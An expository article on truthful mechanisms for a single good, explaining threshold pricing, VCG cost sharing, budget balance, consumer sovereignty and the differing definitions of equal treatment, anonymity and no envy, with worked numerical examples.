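# Equal treatment and consumer sovereignty in truthful mechanisms for a single good

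## What does truthfulness already force on a mechanism for a single good?

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to make a collective decision when the participants know things that the decision-maker does not. The standard example is an auction. A seller has a painting that several people want, and each of them alone knows what it is worth to them. The seller can ask, but people who expect their answers to affect the price have a reason to understate that value. A mechanism is a rule that uses their answers, called bids, to decide who gets the good and what each person pays. It is truthful, or strategyproof, if no bidder can gain by bidding anything other than their true value, whatever the others bid.

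Truthfulness alone permits some odd rules. A rule that always gives the painting to the oldest bidder for free is truthful, because bids don't affect the outcome. Two further conditions exclude it. *Consumer sovereignty* requires that, whatever the others bid, each bidder has some bid that wins. *Equal treatment* requires that two bidders who submit the same bid receive the same allocation and the same price. Both conditions restrict the price each bidder faces, and truthfulness alone already constrains that price considerably.

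### Bids, payments and the threshold theorem

Bidder i has a private value v_i, a non-negative sum of money that only i knows, and submits a bid b_i. The allocation rule uses the bids to pick the winners, and the payment rule sets a payment p_i for each bidder. A winner's utility is v_i − p_i and a loser's is −p_i. The mechanism here is deterministic, meaning it uses no lotteries.

*Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* (Nisan 2007) explains why the two most obvious payment rules fail. If the highest bidder gets the good for free, everyone exaggerates. If the highest bidder pays their own bid, an honest winner gains nothing, so each bidder tries to guess the runner-up's bid and go just above it. In 1961 William Vickrey proposed charging the winner the second-highest bid, which removes the incentives to exaggerate and to underbid.

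*Individual rationality* means that nobody pays more than they bid and losers pay nothing, which rules out fees for taking part. *No positive transfers* means that the mechanism never pays a bidder. Under these two modest conditions, a deterministic mechanism is truthful if and only if each bidder i has a threshold t_i(b_-i), which depends only on the other bidders' bids b_-i, such that i wins with any bid above it, loses with any bid below it, and pays exactly t_i on winning. The threshold may be zero, in which case i gets the good free, or infinite, in which case i can't get it.

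To prove this, we hold the others' bids fixed. Every winning bid must carry the same price p, because otherwise a bidder whose value equalled the bid with the higher price would gain by submitting the one with the lower price. If a bid b won while some higher bid b′ lost, individual rationality would give p ≤ b < b′, and a bidder with value b′ would gain b′ − p by bidding b instead of the truth. Raising a winning bid therefore never makes it lose (the allocation is *monotone*), and the winning bids fill the whole range above some cut-off t. If p were above t, a bidder with a value between them would win by bidding truthfully and pay more than that value, which violates individual rationality. If p were below t, a bidder with a value between them would lose by bidding truthfully and profit by bidding above t. (If t is zero, p could be below t only if it were negative, which the no-positive-transfers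 condition rules out.) So p = t. Conversely, a bidder who faces a fixed price t wants to win when v_i is above t and to lose when it is below, and a truthful bid achieves both.

The theorem can also be stated in terms of a bidder's option set, the term *Endogenous shareholding auctions* (Mackenzie and Trudeau, 2026) uses for the outcomes that a bidder can reach by varying their own report. For a single good, the set has at most two members, "lose and pay nothing" and "win and pay t_i". A truthful mechanism in effect makes each bidder a take-it-or-leave-it offer at a price computed from everyone else's bids.

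Textbooks often call the theorem Myerson's lemma, after Roger Myerson's 1981 work on auctions. Its more general form covers mechanisms that can allocate fractions of a good. If a(b) is the quantity that a bid of b receives, the payment must be b·a(b) minus the area under a from 0 to b, up to a constant. In *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited*, Apt and Heering (2022) found the usual derivations of this formula incomplete. The one in Nisan's chapter uses integration by parts, which fails when a bidder either wins the whole good or gets nothing. For example, if the allocation jumps from 0 to 1 at a bid of 1/2, its slope is zero everywhere else, so the integral gives the winner a price of zero instead of 1/2. Apt and Heering give an elementary proof that covers such jumps, so the theorem still holds.

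The theorem doesn't determine whether a bidder wins with a bid exactly equal to the threshold. Winning at price t_i and losing at price zero then both give the bidder zero utility, so truthfulness is satisfied either way. Massó, Nicolò and colleagues (2015), in *On Cost Sharing in the Provision of a Binary and Excludable Public Good*, always let such a bidder in, and note that none of their results depends on it. Other theorems do assume a tie-breaking rule. For instance, Mazorra (2024), in *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods*, assumes *upper semi-continuity*, under which a bidder who bids exactly the threshold wins. Ties matter to equal treatment because if two people both bid 10 for one painting in a second-price auction, each faces a threshold of 10, and they can't both have it.

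### One painting, three bids

In a second-price auction with bids of 10, 8 and 6, each bidder's threshold is the highest bid among the others, so the thresholds are 8, 10 and 10. The first bidder bids above their threshold, so they win and pay 8, for a gain of 2. The second could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for a good they value at 8.

In the same auction, "no positive transfers" rules out payments that truthfulness alone would allow. The mechanism would still be truthful if it also gave each bidder a lump sum that depended only on the others' bids, since nobody can influence their own lump sum. Massó and colleagues state the theorem in this wider form, where a winner pays the threshold minus the lump sum and a loser simply receives the lump sum. Mackenzie and Trudeau describe one such scheme, the Bailey–Cavallo mechanism, which gives each of the n bidders 1/n of the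 second-highest bid among the other bidders. With bids of 10, 8 and 6, the lump sums are 2, 2 and about 2.67, so about 6.67 of the 8 that the winner pays goes back to the bidders. Returning the money is attractive if nobody in particular owns the painting, as when three heirs bid for it. No positive transfers rules out these lump sums, so the winner's price is just the threshold.

### A good that people can share

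Now suppose the good has a fixed cost of 1 and any number of people can use it once it exists. Massó and colleagues suggest the example of a password-protected course of recorded lectures, which costs the same to make however many students enrol. The lecturer can shut out anyone who hasn't paid.

*Efficiency* means choosing the winners to maximise welfare, which is their total value minus the cost of serving them. An efficient rule produces the lectures whenever the values add up to at least 1, and then admits everybody because one more viewer costs nothing. The truthful way to do this is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which charges each person the loss that their presence causes to everyone else. If the others' bids already reach 1, the lectures would be produced without bidder i, so i pays nothing. If the others' bids fall short, i's bid decides whether the lectures are produced,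 and i pays the shortfall if they are. The threshold for i is therefore max{0, 1 minus the sum of the others' bids}.

Suppose two people bid 0.7 and 0.6. The bids total 1.3, so the rule produces the lectures. The first person pays 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the second pays 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Together they cover 0.7 of the cost of 1, and someone else has to pay the remaining 0.3. With three bids of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the payments are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the deficit is 0.7. Payments fall short whenever the bids total more than 1 and at least two of them are above zero.

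The two-person case shows why. The lectures create a surplus of 0.3. The first person gains 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and the second gains 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so each gains the entire surplus, and their combined gain of 0.6 is twice what the lectures create. Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, prove a general version for submodular costs, meaning that the extra cost of one more user never rises as the group grows. They show that, under individual rationality and no positive transfers, the only truthful and efficient mechanism gives each user a gain equal to the welfare that the user's presence adds, and that this mechanism never collects more than the cost.

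### Efficiency against the budget

A mechanism satisfies *budget balance* if payments add up to exactly the cost of serving the winners, and *no deficit* if they add up to at least that cost. The VCG rule for the lectures fails both, and no other truthful, individually rational prices would fix this. Massó and colleagues show this using the bid pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An efficient rule serves both people in all three cases. At (1, 0), the second person bids 0, so individual rationality lets them in free. Their price can't depend on their own bid, so when the first person bids 1, the second gets in free whatever they bid. The same argument at (0, 1) applies to the first person. At (1, 1), both therefore get in free and nobody pays the cost.

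At (1, 0) the total value equals the cost, so serving nobody would be equally efficient. Massó and colleagues remove this tie in a footnote by replacing the zero with a small positive number ε. Serving both people is then strictly better, each pays at most ε at (1, 1), and 2ε still doesn't cover the cost of 1.

The argument depends on individual rationality. Without that condition, a truthful and efficient mechanism can avoid a deficit, but it still cannot always balance exactly. Green, Kohlberg and Laffont proved in 1976 that no such mechanism covers the cost exactly at every list of bids, even if it may charge losers. In *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, Guo (2026) drops both individual rationality and no positive transfers, and studies how much of the achievable welfare must be lost as surplus payments when a bridge of cost 1 is open to everyone.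 His mechanism never runs a deficit, and the share it wastes in the worst case tends to zero as the number of people n grows. The bound shrinks extremely slowly, in proportion to 1/log log n (log log n is about 2.6 for a million people), but the best earlier guarantee for arbitrary values tended to a loss of one half. The drawback is that someone who has no use for the bridge may have to help pay for it.

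Outside information can also resolve the clash. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, works out how much of it a designer would need. Suppose two neighbours are settling a boundary dispute, S is the total gain from the best settlement, and the designer learns from another source that S lies between r/2 and r. A truthful rule can then give each neighbour a gain of S − r/2. Neither loses, because S is at least r/2. Their gains add up to 2S − r, which is no more than S, so nobody has to subsidise the deal. The budget balances exactly only if S = r. Nakamura proves in general that rough bounds on the surplus are enough to avoid a deficit, that exact balance requires knowing the exact surplus, and that no coarser version of that information suffices in either case.

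A designer who has no such information and won't force anyone to contribute must give up either efficiency or a balanced budget. Most work on sharing costs gives up some efficiency, and then needs a measure of how much. *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2009) cites a theorem by Feigenbaum and colleagues that every truthful mechanism that roughly balances its budget will, at some list of values, serve nobody although serving people would have created positive welfare. The worst-case share of welfare achieved is therefore zero for all such mechanisms, so it can't be used to compare them. The paper instead uses *social cost*, the cost incurred plus the total value of the people who go without. Welfare and social cost always add up to the total value of everyone present, so the same outcome is best on both measures, but ratios of social cost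 can distinguish a bad mechanism from a tolerable one. With values of 0.7 and 0.6, producing the lectures has a social cost of 1 and producing nothing has a social cost of 1.3.

### Four kinds of supply

How restrictive the budget constraint is depends on the cost of serving another person. Roughgarden and Sundararajan cover all the cases in one framework by describing supply as a cost function over sets of winners. For example, a single painting costs nothing to supply to one winner and an infinite amount to supply to two.

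| Supply | Cost of serving k people | Example | What the VCG rule collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One winner only | 0 for one, infinite for more | A painting | The second-highest bid, so never a deficit |
| Shared good, fixed cost | 1 for any k above zero | Recorded lectures | At most the cost, and usually less |
| Rising cost per head | Each extra person costs at least as much as the last | Public housing on scarce land | At least the cost, and often a profit |
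| Unlimited copies | 0 for any k | A digital file | Nothing, which is also the cost |

The housing example is Mackenzie and Trudeau's. The clash disappears for a file that anyone can copy at no cost. Giving it to everybody free is truthful, efficient and exactly balanced, and only the seller, who earns nothing, has reason to object.

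## What does consumer sovereignty require, and what does it rule out?

A mechanism that never serves anyone balances its budget, because it costs nothing and collects nothing. It is also truthful, since bids have no effect on it, and nobody pays more than they bid. A designer who gives up efficiency to balance the budget needs another condition to rule out this mechanism, and consumer sovereignty does so.

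Consumer sovereignty goes back to a 1996 preprint by Moulin and Shenker, who call a mechanism "reasonable" if it satisfies this condition, individual rationality and no positive transfers. The journal version, *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 2001), again compares efficient mechanisms with budget-balanced ones.

The preprint derives consumer sovereignty for efficient mechanisms instead of assuming it. With submodular costs, adding a user to a group never costs more than serving that user alone. Anyone who bids at least this stand-alone cost therefore adds at least as much value as cost to any group they join, so the efficient mechanism serves them. For the recorded lectures, the stand-alone cost is 1, and the VCG threshold never exceeds 1.

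Moulin and Shenker have to assume consumer sovereignty for budget-balanced mechanisms. They restate a theorem from Moulin's companion paper, *Incremental Cost Sharing*, about budget-balanced mechanisms that also withstand manipulation by groups. Under the three "reasonable" conditions, every such mechanism amounts to a formula that divides the cost of any group among its members, with nobody's share rising as the group grows. The theorem would be false without consumer sovereignty. A mechanism that serves nobody meets all the other conditions but fits no such formula, because any such formula would serve people who valued the good highly enough to accept their shares. The same is true of a mechanism that permanently excludes a few people and works sensibly among the rest.

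Schoppmann's *Collusion-Resistant Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (2009) gives a practical example of the trivial solution. Several logistics companies want to share the cost of opening a cargo airport on Sundays. An empty flight schedule costs nothing to run, but it is usually a poor choice because each company bears a cost of its own when its flight stays on the ground.

### One winning bid or many

A bidder has a winning bid exactly when their threshold is finite. Consumer sovereignty therefore means that t_i(b_-i) is finite for every bidder i and every list b_-i of the others' bids. Each bidder always gets an offer at some price, though the price may be very high.

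Moulin and Shenker's own definition is more demanding, as is Schoppmann's. Both require each bidder to have a single bid that wins against every possible list of other bids. We call this *uniform* consumer sovereignty. In terms of thresholds, each bidder i has a ceiling T_i that t_i(b_-i) never exceeds, so any bid above T_i wins whatever the others bid.

Both versions appear in the literature under the same name. Mazorra lets the winning bid depend on the others' bids, in a framework taken from *Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?* (Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2008). Some statements fit either reading. For example, the lecture notes *Introduction to Cost Sharing* (Karlin and Giotis, 2005) require only that for every i there is a u_i that puts i among the winners, and don't mention the other bids.

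The second-price auction satisfies consumer sovereignty but not the uniform version. Each bidder's threshold is the highest rival bid, which is always finite, so a high enough bid wins. But rival bids can be arbitrarily large, so no single bid is guaranteed to win. For example, a bid of a million beats bids of 8 and 6 but loses to a bid of two million.

No way of selling one painting to two or more bidders can meet the uniform version of consumer sovereignty, which requires that each bidder have a bid that wins whatever the others bid. If two bidders had such bids, both could submit them at once, and both would have to win the painting. The uniform version suits goods that people can share, which Moulin and Shenker were studying. Any comparison that includes the painting has to use the weaker version.

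### The right to refuse

Neither version guarantees a bidder a way to make sure of losing. Moulin and Shenker deliberately allow someone who bids zero to get the good, as long as they pay nothing. Under the VCG rule for the lectures, this happens whenever the others' bids add up to more than 1.

Schoppmann allows negative bids so that a bidder can also be sure of losing. Individual rationality keeps a winner's price at or below the bid, so a winner with a negative bid would pay a negative price. The no-positive-transfers condition forbids negative prices, so a negative bid always loses. Some authors use "strong consumer sovereignty" to mean that each bidder has both a bid that always wins and a bid that always loses. Pountourakis and Vidali, in *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing*, also adopt the convention that a negative bid means no service.

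A bidder acting alone gains nothing from being able to opt out, since getting an unwanted good for free does no harm in this model. The option matters when bidders collude, because someone who doesn't care whether they get the good can choose whichever outcome helps a friend. Schoppmann points to a family of mechanisms, due to Immorlica and colleagues and to Penna and Ventre, that resists group manipulation only if bidders can't opt out.

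### When values have a known upper limit

So far, bids could be any non-negative number. Suppose instead that nobody values the painting at more than 100, and the mechanism accepts only bids from 0 to 100. A finite threshold is no longer enough, because a bidder who faces a threshold of 150 can never win. The threshold must be below 100, or equal to 100 with the tie going to the bidder.

Under this limit, the two versions of consumer sovereignty coincide. Raising a winning bid never makes it lose, so if any permitted bid wins, a bid of 100 wins too. A bidder with consumer sovereignty can therefore always win by bidding 100. Two bidders for the painting can't both have this guarantee, because both might bid 100. The second-price auction violates consumer sovereignty here because if one bidder bids 100, the other can at best tie. If the mechanism accepts only bids strictly below 100, the auction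 satisfies consumer sovereignty again, because a bidder can always bid between the highest other bid and the limit.

A different problem arises if the limit on bids is below the cost of the lectures. Suppose nobody can bid more than 0.8, and everyone except bidder i bids zero. The others pay nothing, by individual rationality, so bidder i would have to cover the whole cost of 1 but can pay at most 0.8. Every mechanism that avoids a deficit therefore violates consumer sovereignty, even though two people with values of 0.8 could cover the cost between them.

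One way to avoid both problems is to accept any non-negative bid, even though values have a limit. Consumer sovereignty then offers less protection. If no value exceeds 100, a seller who sets a minimum price of 200 still satisfies the condition, because a bid of 201 would win if no one bid higher. But truthful bidders never bid above 100, so the painting never sells.

### Rules that fail and rules that pass

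The thresholds make it easy to check whether a particular rule satisfies consumer sovereignty. In the table, bids can again be any non-negative number.

| Rule | Thresholds | Consumer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever gets the good | Infinite for everyone | Fails |
| The oldest bidder gets the painting free | 0 for the oldest, infinite for the rest | Fails |
| A second-price auction that ignores bidder 3 | Infinite for bidder 3, highest eligible rival bid for the rest | Fails |
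| A museum may buy the painting for 100, and if it declines, a collector may buy it for 5 | 100 for the museum; 5 for the collector if the museum bids below 100, otherwise infinite | Fails |
| A second-price auction with a minimum price of one million | The larger of one million and the highest rival bid | Holds |
| A digital file costs students 10 and companies 1,000 | 10 or 1,000 | Holds |
| People take turns, in a fixed order, to pay for the lectures | 0 if someone earlier in the order bids at least 1, otherwise 1 | Holds |

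The museum's right of first refusal is the least obvious failure. The collector is usually offered the painting at 5, but if the museum bids 100 or more, the collector cannot win with any bid, however high. The condition is violated if even one list of bids shuts a bidder out. The seller could still favour the museum without shutting anyone out, for example by counting its bid double. The museum's threshold would then be half the collector's bid, and the collector's would be twice the museum's bid, so both would always be finite.

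Priority causes no such problem for the lectures, because one person's access doesn't block anyone else's. The mechanism in the last row of the table goes down the list until someone bids at least 1. That person pays the full cost, and everyone later in the order gets in free. With bids of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.1, the first person is excluded, the second pays 1 and the third gets in free. This is harsh on the first person, whom the lecturer could admit at no extra cost. But any of the three can secure a place by bidding more than 1, which is all that consumer sovereignty requires. Moulin and Shenker treat such orders as a legitimate choice for a designer who wants to recognise seniority or earlier contributions to a project. The designer would then put the people with the strongest claims last, where they are most likely to get in free.

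### The ceiling that a balanced budget adds

Consumer sovereignty alone does not limit how high a finite threshold can be, but adding budget balance does for a shared good with a fixed cost. If a truthful mechanism for the lectures satisfies individual rationality, no positive transfers, budget balance and consumer sovereignty, then every threshold is at most 1.

To see this, suppose that for some list of other bids, bidder i's threshold were 1.2. By bidding 2, bidder i would win and pay 1.2. The others pay at least zero, by no positive transfers, so the total would be at least 1.2. But the lectures cost 1 however many people watch them, so there would be a surplus, which contradicts budget balance. The same contradiction follows from any finite threshold above 1. The argument does not cover an infinite threshold, because bidder i then never wins and never pays. Excluding that case requires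 consumer sovereignty.

The mechanism reaches this ceiling when everyone else bids zero, because the others then pay nothing and bidder i's threshold must be exactly 1. If the mechanism only has to avoid a deficit, the same reasoning shows that this threshold is at least 1, but it can be much higher.

For the lectures, budget balance therefore makes the two versions of consumer sovereignty equivalent, since every bid above 1 wins, whatever the others do. The argument also works when the budget is only approximately balanced. Mazorra calls a mechanism β-budget-balanced if it collects at least the cost and at most β times the cost, and the ceiling then becomes β.

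For goods that cost nothing to supply, the ceiling is zero. With a digital file, this means everybody gets a free copy. With a painting that the seller already has, exact balance would require the payments to add up to zero. Every threshold would then be zero, and two bidders with positive bids would both have to win, which is impossible with only one painting. A truthful sale of one painting with consumer sovereignty and no payments to bidders must therefore sometimes collect money. So the three heirs in the earlier example can't keep all the money among themselves unless they give up one of these conditions.

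### Does it guarantee reasonable welfare?

Consumer sovereignty rules out useless mechanisms, but we can also ask whether it guarantees a tolerable level of welfare. A mechanism has a finite welfare guarantee if, for some number α, its social cost (the cost incurred plus the value of those left out) is always at most α times the lowest achievable. For the lectures, the lowest achievable social cost is the smaller of 1 and the total value, because the best choice is either to admit everybody at a cost of 1 or to produce nothing and lose the total value.

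A mechanism for the lectures that violates consumer sovereignty has no such guarantee. Suppose bidder i faces an infinite threshold when the others make certain bids, and let the others' values equal those bids. If bidder i's value is M, bidder i loses however large M is, so the social cost is at least M. Producing the lectures and admitting everyone would have a social cost of 1, so the ratio is at least M, which can be arbitrarily large.

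To prove that every mechanism of a given type has a worst-case ratio of at least 5, for example, it's enough to consider those that satisfy consumer sovereignty, because the rest have unbounded ratios.

Mazorra makes the stronger claim that a mechanism has a finite guarantee if and only if it satisfies consumer sovereignty. He credits this to Dobzinski and colleagues, adding in a footnote that their paper explicitly proves only one of the two implications but that the argument for the other is essentially the same. However, consumer sovereignty as he defines it does not imply a finite guarantee without a condition on the budget.

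Suppose two people face the thresholds t_1 = 1 + b_2 and t_2 = 1 + b_1. Both thresholds are always finite, so consumer sovereignty holds. To win, a person must outbid the other by at least 1, so they can't both win, and a winner pays at least 1, which covers the cost. The rule is anonymous because it treats the two people symmetrically, and it is upper semi-continuous if it admits anyone who bids exactly their threshold. If both people value the lectures at M, each faces a threshold of M + 1 and both lose. The social cost is then 2M, while producing the lectures would have cost 1 (the best outcome as long as M is at least 1/2). With M = 100 the social cost is 200 times the minimum possible, and the ratio grows without limit as M does.

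That mechanism fails by charging too much, but a mechanism can also fail by charging too little. One example produces the lectures whatever the bids are and admits everyone free. All thresholds are zero, so even uniform consumer sovereignty holds. If two people each value the lectures at 0.01, the social cost is 1, compared with 0.02 if nothing were produced. The ratio is 50, and it also grows without limit as the values shrink.

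Budget balance removes both problems. If the total value is below 1, the winners couldn't pay 1 between them without somebody paying more than their value, so the mechanism serves nobody, which is the best outcome. If the total value is at least 1, the lowest achievable social cost is 1. Each loser's value is at most their threshold, which is at most 1. If all n people lose, the social cost is therefore at most n. If some win, it is 1 plus at most n − 1 for the losers, which is also at most n. The ratio therefore never exceeds n.

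The priority order can come arbitrarily close to this bound. If all n people value the lectures at 0.99, nobody will pay the full cost of 1 alone, so the mechanism serves no one. The social cost is then 0.99n, compared with 1 if the lectures were produced. For a hundred people, the social cost is 99 times the optimum, even though the mechanism is truthful, balances its budget and satisfies consumer sovereignty.

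This argument requires only that payments always cover the cost, not that they equal it, and that the thresholds have some common ceiling T. The ratio is then at most nT. Uniform consumer sovereignty provides such a ceiling. Conversely, a mechanism with a guarantee of α can't have a threshold above α, because a bidder could then lose with a value greater than α, when admitting everybody would have cost only 1. So for the lectures, a truthful mechanism that never runs a deficit has a finite welfare guarantee if and only if it satisfies uniform consumer sovereignty. Mazorra's statement is correct for these mechanisms if Moulin and Shenker's original condition replaces his version. The equivalence doesn't extend to the painting, where the second-price auction always achieves the lowest possible social cost even though its thresholds have no ceiling.

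## What does equal treatment require, and how do its versions differ?

Consumer sovereignty guarantees each bidder a price, but that price can differ between bidders. A seller may charge students 10 for a digital file and companies 1,000, so if a student and a company both bid 50, only the student gets the file. Equal treatment forbids this. The literature contains several versions of equal treatment, sometimes under the same name, and a mechanism can satisfy one while violating another.

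### Four conditions

For a list of bids b, let x_i(b) be 1 if bidder i wins and 0 if i loses, and let p_i(b) be i's payment. A truthful bidder's gain is u_i(b) = b_i·x_i(b) − p_i(b). Each condition below must hold for every b and all bidders i and j.

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | If b_i = b_j, then x_i(b) = x_j(b) and p_i(b) = p_j(b) | Same bid, same allocation and price |
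| Equal welfare for equals | If b_i = b_j, then u_i(b) = u_j(b) | Same bid, same gain, though one may win and the other lose |
| Anonymity | x_σ(i)(σ(b)) = x_i(b) and p_σ(i)(σ(b)) = p_i(b) for every permutation σ | Exchanging names exchanges outcomes and changes nothing else |
| No envy | u_i(b) ≥ b_i·x_j(b) − p_j(b) | Nobody prefers another bidder's allocation and price |

In the anonymity formula, σ(b) is the list in which bidder σ(i) submits the bid that i submitted in b.

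Different authors use "equal treatment of equals" to mean different things. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2026), in *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, use it for the welfare version. Deb and Pai (2017), in *Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions*, use it to mean that people who make the same report receive the same allocation.

No envy goes back to a 1967 paper by Foley. Thomson's *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) distinguishes "punctual" requirements, which apply to each situation separately, from "relational" ones, which concern how a rule's choices in different situations relate. Of the four conditions, only anonymity is relational. We can detect a violation of any of the others from one list of bids and its outcome, but we may need two lists and their outcomes to detect a violation of anonymity.

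Three implications hold in general:

- *Anonymity implies equal treatment.* If i and j submit the same bid, exchanging their names leaves the list of bids as it was, so the outcome stays the same. Anonymity says that i and j have exchanged outcomes, so their outcomes must have been identical.
- *Equal treatment implies equal welfare for equals.* Two people with the same value, allocation and price have the same gain.
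- *No envy implies equal welfare for equals.* If i and j have the same value, i values j's outcome exactly as j does. Since i doesn't envy j, u_i is at least u_j, and the same argument with the names reversed makes u_j at least u_i.

Together, these implications mean that anonymity implies equal welfare. No other implications hold in general, and three mechanisms provide all the counterexamples.

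| Mechanism | Equal treatment | Equal welfare for equals | Anonymity | No envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, with ties going to the older bidder | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Two bidders with thresholds t_1(x) = x + 1 and t_2(x) = x + 2, where x is the other's bid | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| VCG rule for the recorded lectures | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Suppose two people both bid 10 in the second-price auction, and the older one wins and pays 10. Neither gains anything or envies the other, but their allocations differ. In the VCG example with bids of 0.7 and 0.6, the first person pays 0.4 and the second pays 0.3 for the same lectures. The rule uses the same formula for everyone, but the first person would prefer the second person's price.

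### Equal treatment as a condition on thresholds

Suppose bidders i and j both bid b, and let t_i and t_j be the thresholds they then face. Bidder i gains b − t_i if t_i is below b and nothing otherwise, and the same goes for j. Their gains are therefore equal exactly when t_i = t_j ≤ b or both thresholds are at least b.

Equal welfare for equals requires only this. Equal treatment also restricts what happens when a bid exactly matches a threshold. If both people bid 10 and face thresholds of 10 and 12, neither can gain anything, but the second loses, so equal treatment requires the first to lose too. Under upper semi-continuity, however, the first person would win. With that tie-breaking rule, equal treatment requires the two thresholds either to be equal and at most the common bid b, or both to exceed b.

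Several rules from the previous section fail this test. The student and company prices for the file fail because the two could both bid 50, which lies between their prices. When a museum and a collector both bid 10 in the auction that counts the museum's bid double, the museum's threshold is 5 and the collector's is 20. Under the priority order for the lectures, two people who bid 1.2 can both get in, but one pays 1 and the other pays nothing.

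Equal treatment directly compares bidders only when they tie, not when they bid 10.00 and 10.01. But a bidder's threshold doesn't depend on their own bid, so a threshold fixed at a tie still applies if that bidder changes their bid. Suppose the student can buy the file for 10 when the company bids 50. If both bid 50, the student wins and pays 10, so the company must as well. The company's threshold is therefore 10 when the student bids 50, whatever the company bids.

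Equal treatment does not limit how much thresholds above the tied bid can differ. With t_1(x) = x + 1 and t_2(x) = x + 2, two equal bids of x both fall short of their thresholds, so both bidders lose and equal treatment holds. Yet against a rival bid of 10, bidder 1 wins by bidding more than 11, while bidder 2 must bid more than 12. Equal treatment would still hold if t_2(x) were x + 1,000,000 or even infinite, though consumer sovereignty would rule out an infinite threshold.

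### Why anonymity is stronger

Anonymity requires that all bidders face the same threshold function t and that t not depend on the order of the others' bids. For three bidders, Massó and colleagues write this as t_1(x, y) = t_2(x, y) = t_3(x, y) = t_3(y, x). A two-bidder mechanism violates anonymity if bidder 1's threshold is x + 1 and bidder 2's is x + 2, where x is the other's bid. If bidder 1 bids 11.5 and bidder 2 bids 10, bidder 1 wins and pays 11. If they exchange bids, bidder 2 faces a threshold of 12 and loses with the same bid of 11.5.

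Some authors define anonymity by exchanging only two people at a time. *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* (2020) requires that when two people exchange preferences, each receives what the other received before, and places no condition on third parties. This is equivalent to a definition that also covers third parties, though it sounds weaker. For example, suppose bidders 1, 2 and 3 bid 10, 8 and 6. If bidders 2 and 3 exchange bids, bidder 1's outcome can't change, because the same bids can be reached through three exchanges that each involve the bid of 10. Bidders 1 and 2 exchange, giving 8, 10 and 6; then bidders 2 and 3, giving 8, 6 and 10; then bidders 1 and 3, giving 10, 6 and 8. The outcome attached to the bid of 10 moves with it each time, so bidder 1 ends with the original outcome.

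Massó and colleagues define anonymity by the permutation formula and note that Dobzinski and colleagues call it "equal treatment". Mazorra, who also cites Dobzinski and colleagues, defines equal treatment in terms of equal bids and calls it a weaker version of anonymity. The thresholds x + 1 and x + 2 show that it is weaker.

Confusing anonymity with equal treatment does not affect the argument in which the confusion occurs. Massó and colleagues use an anonymous mechanism to show that a theorem by Dobzinski and colleagues about equal treatment fails if payments may exceed the cost. Every anonymous mechanism satisfies equal treatment, so the counterexample is valid. However, a theorem about all anonymous mechanisms need not hold for every mechanism with equal treatment.

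Anonymity also has a welfare version, which requires only that two people who swap preferences also swap welfare levels. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (2025) traces it to a 2012 paper by Ashlagi and Serizawa. The second-price auction satisfies this version however it breaks ties, because a tied winner gains nothing, so this version doesn't imply equal treatment.

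### What no envy adds

For a single painting, equal welfare for equals implies no envy. Suppose bidder 1 wins at price p and bidder 2 loses despite bidding more than p. If bidder 1's bid is changed to match bidder 2's, bidder 1's threshold is still p, so bidder 1 still wins, with a positive gain. Equal welfare then requires bidder 2 to make the same gain, which is impossible because only a winner can gain and there is only one painting. So no loser can envy the winner. The winner can't envy a loser either, because losers gain nothing.

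This argument relies on the rule that the mechanism never pays bidders. The Bailey–Cavallo scheme, which returns part of the painting's price, gives the losers in the earlier example lump sums of 2 and about 2.67. It uses the same formula for everyone and satisfies the welfare version of anonymity, but the loser who receives 2 would prefer the other's 2.67. *Constrained-optimal strategy-proof assignment* (Sprumont, 2013) imposes anonymity and no envy as separate conditions in a single-object model with monetary transfers.

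For auctions of several objects, Tierney (2022) proves that the welfare version of anonymity does imply no envy if welfare also varies continuously with the bids and the mechanism satisfies weak pairwise strategy-proofness, a condition on manipulation by pairs. The VCG rule for the lectures is outside that model, but a pair can easily manipulate it. If the people with values of 0.7 and 0.6 both bid 1, they both get in free.

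When people can share the good, the no-envy condition has much stronger consequences than equal treatment. If two winners paid different prices, the one paying more would envy the other, so all winners pay the same price p. A loser who valued the good at more than p would envy the winners, so the mechanism must serve everyone with a value above p. Individual rationality rules out serving anyone with a value below p. Whenever the mechanism serves anybody, the outcome is therefore equivalent to posting one price and selling to everyone willing to pay it. Conversely, any such outcome is free of envy.

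Deb and Razzolini proposed a related condition called *free entry*, which Massó and colleagues discuss. It requires the mechanism to admit anyone whose value exceeds what some winner pays. The VCG rule for the lectures satisfies free entry because it admits everybody or nobody, but it violates no envy because its prices differ.

An anonymous mechanism that covers its costs can leave envy. Massó and colleagues construct one for three people. With bids of 0.4, 0.7 and 1/3, one version of it admits the second and third people and excludes the first. The third person pays at most 1/3, which is less than the first person bid, so the first envies the third. This doesn't violate equal treatment, since no two of the bids are equal.

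No envy doesn't determine how many people to serve. Suppose the bids for the lectures are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the payments must add up to exactly 1 if the lectures are produced. Nobody is envious if all three people are served at 1/3 each, if only the first two are served at 1/2 each, or if the lectures aren't produced.

### Reasons for imposing equal treatment

Kazumura and colleagues begin with Aristotle's claim in the *Politics* that justice is "equality for those who are equal, and not for all". They choose the welfare version of equal treatment because it is one of the weakest readings of that maxim. Anonymity and no envy each imply it, so results that assume only the welfare version also apply to mechanisms that satisfy either of those conditions.

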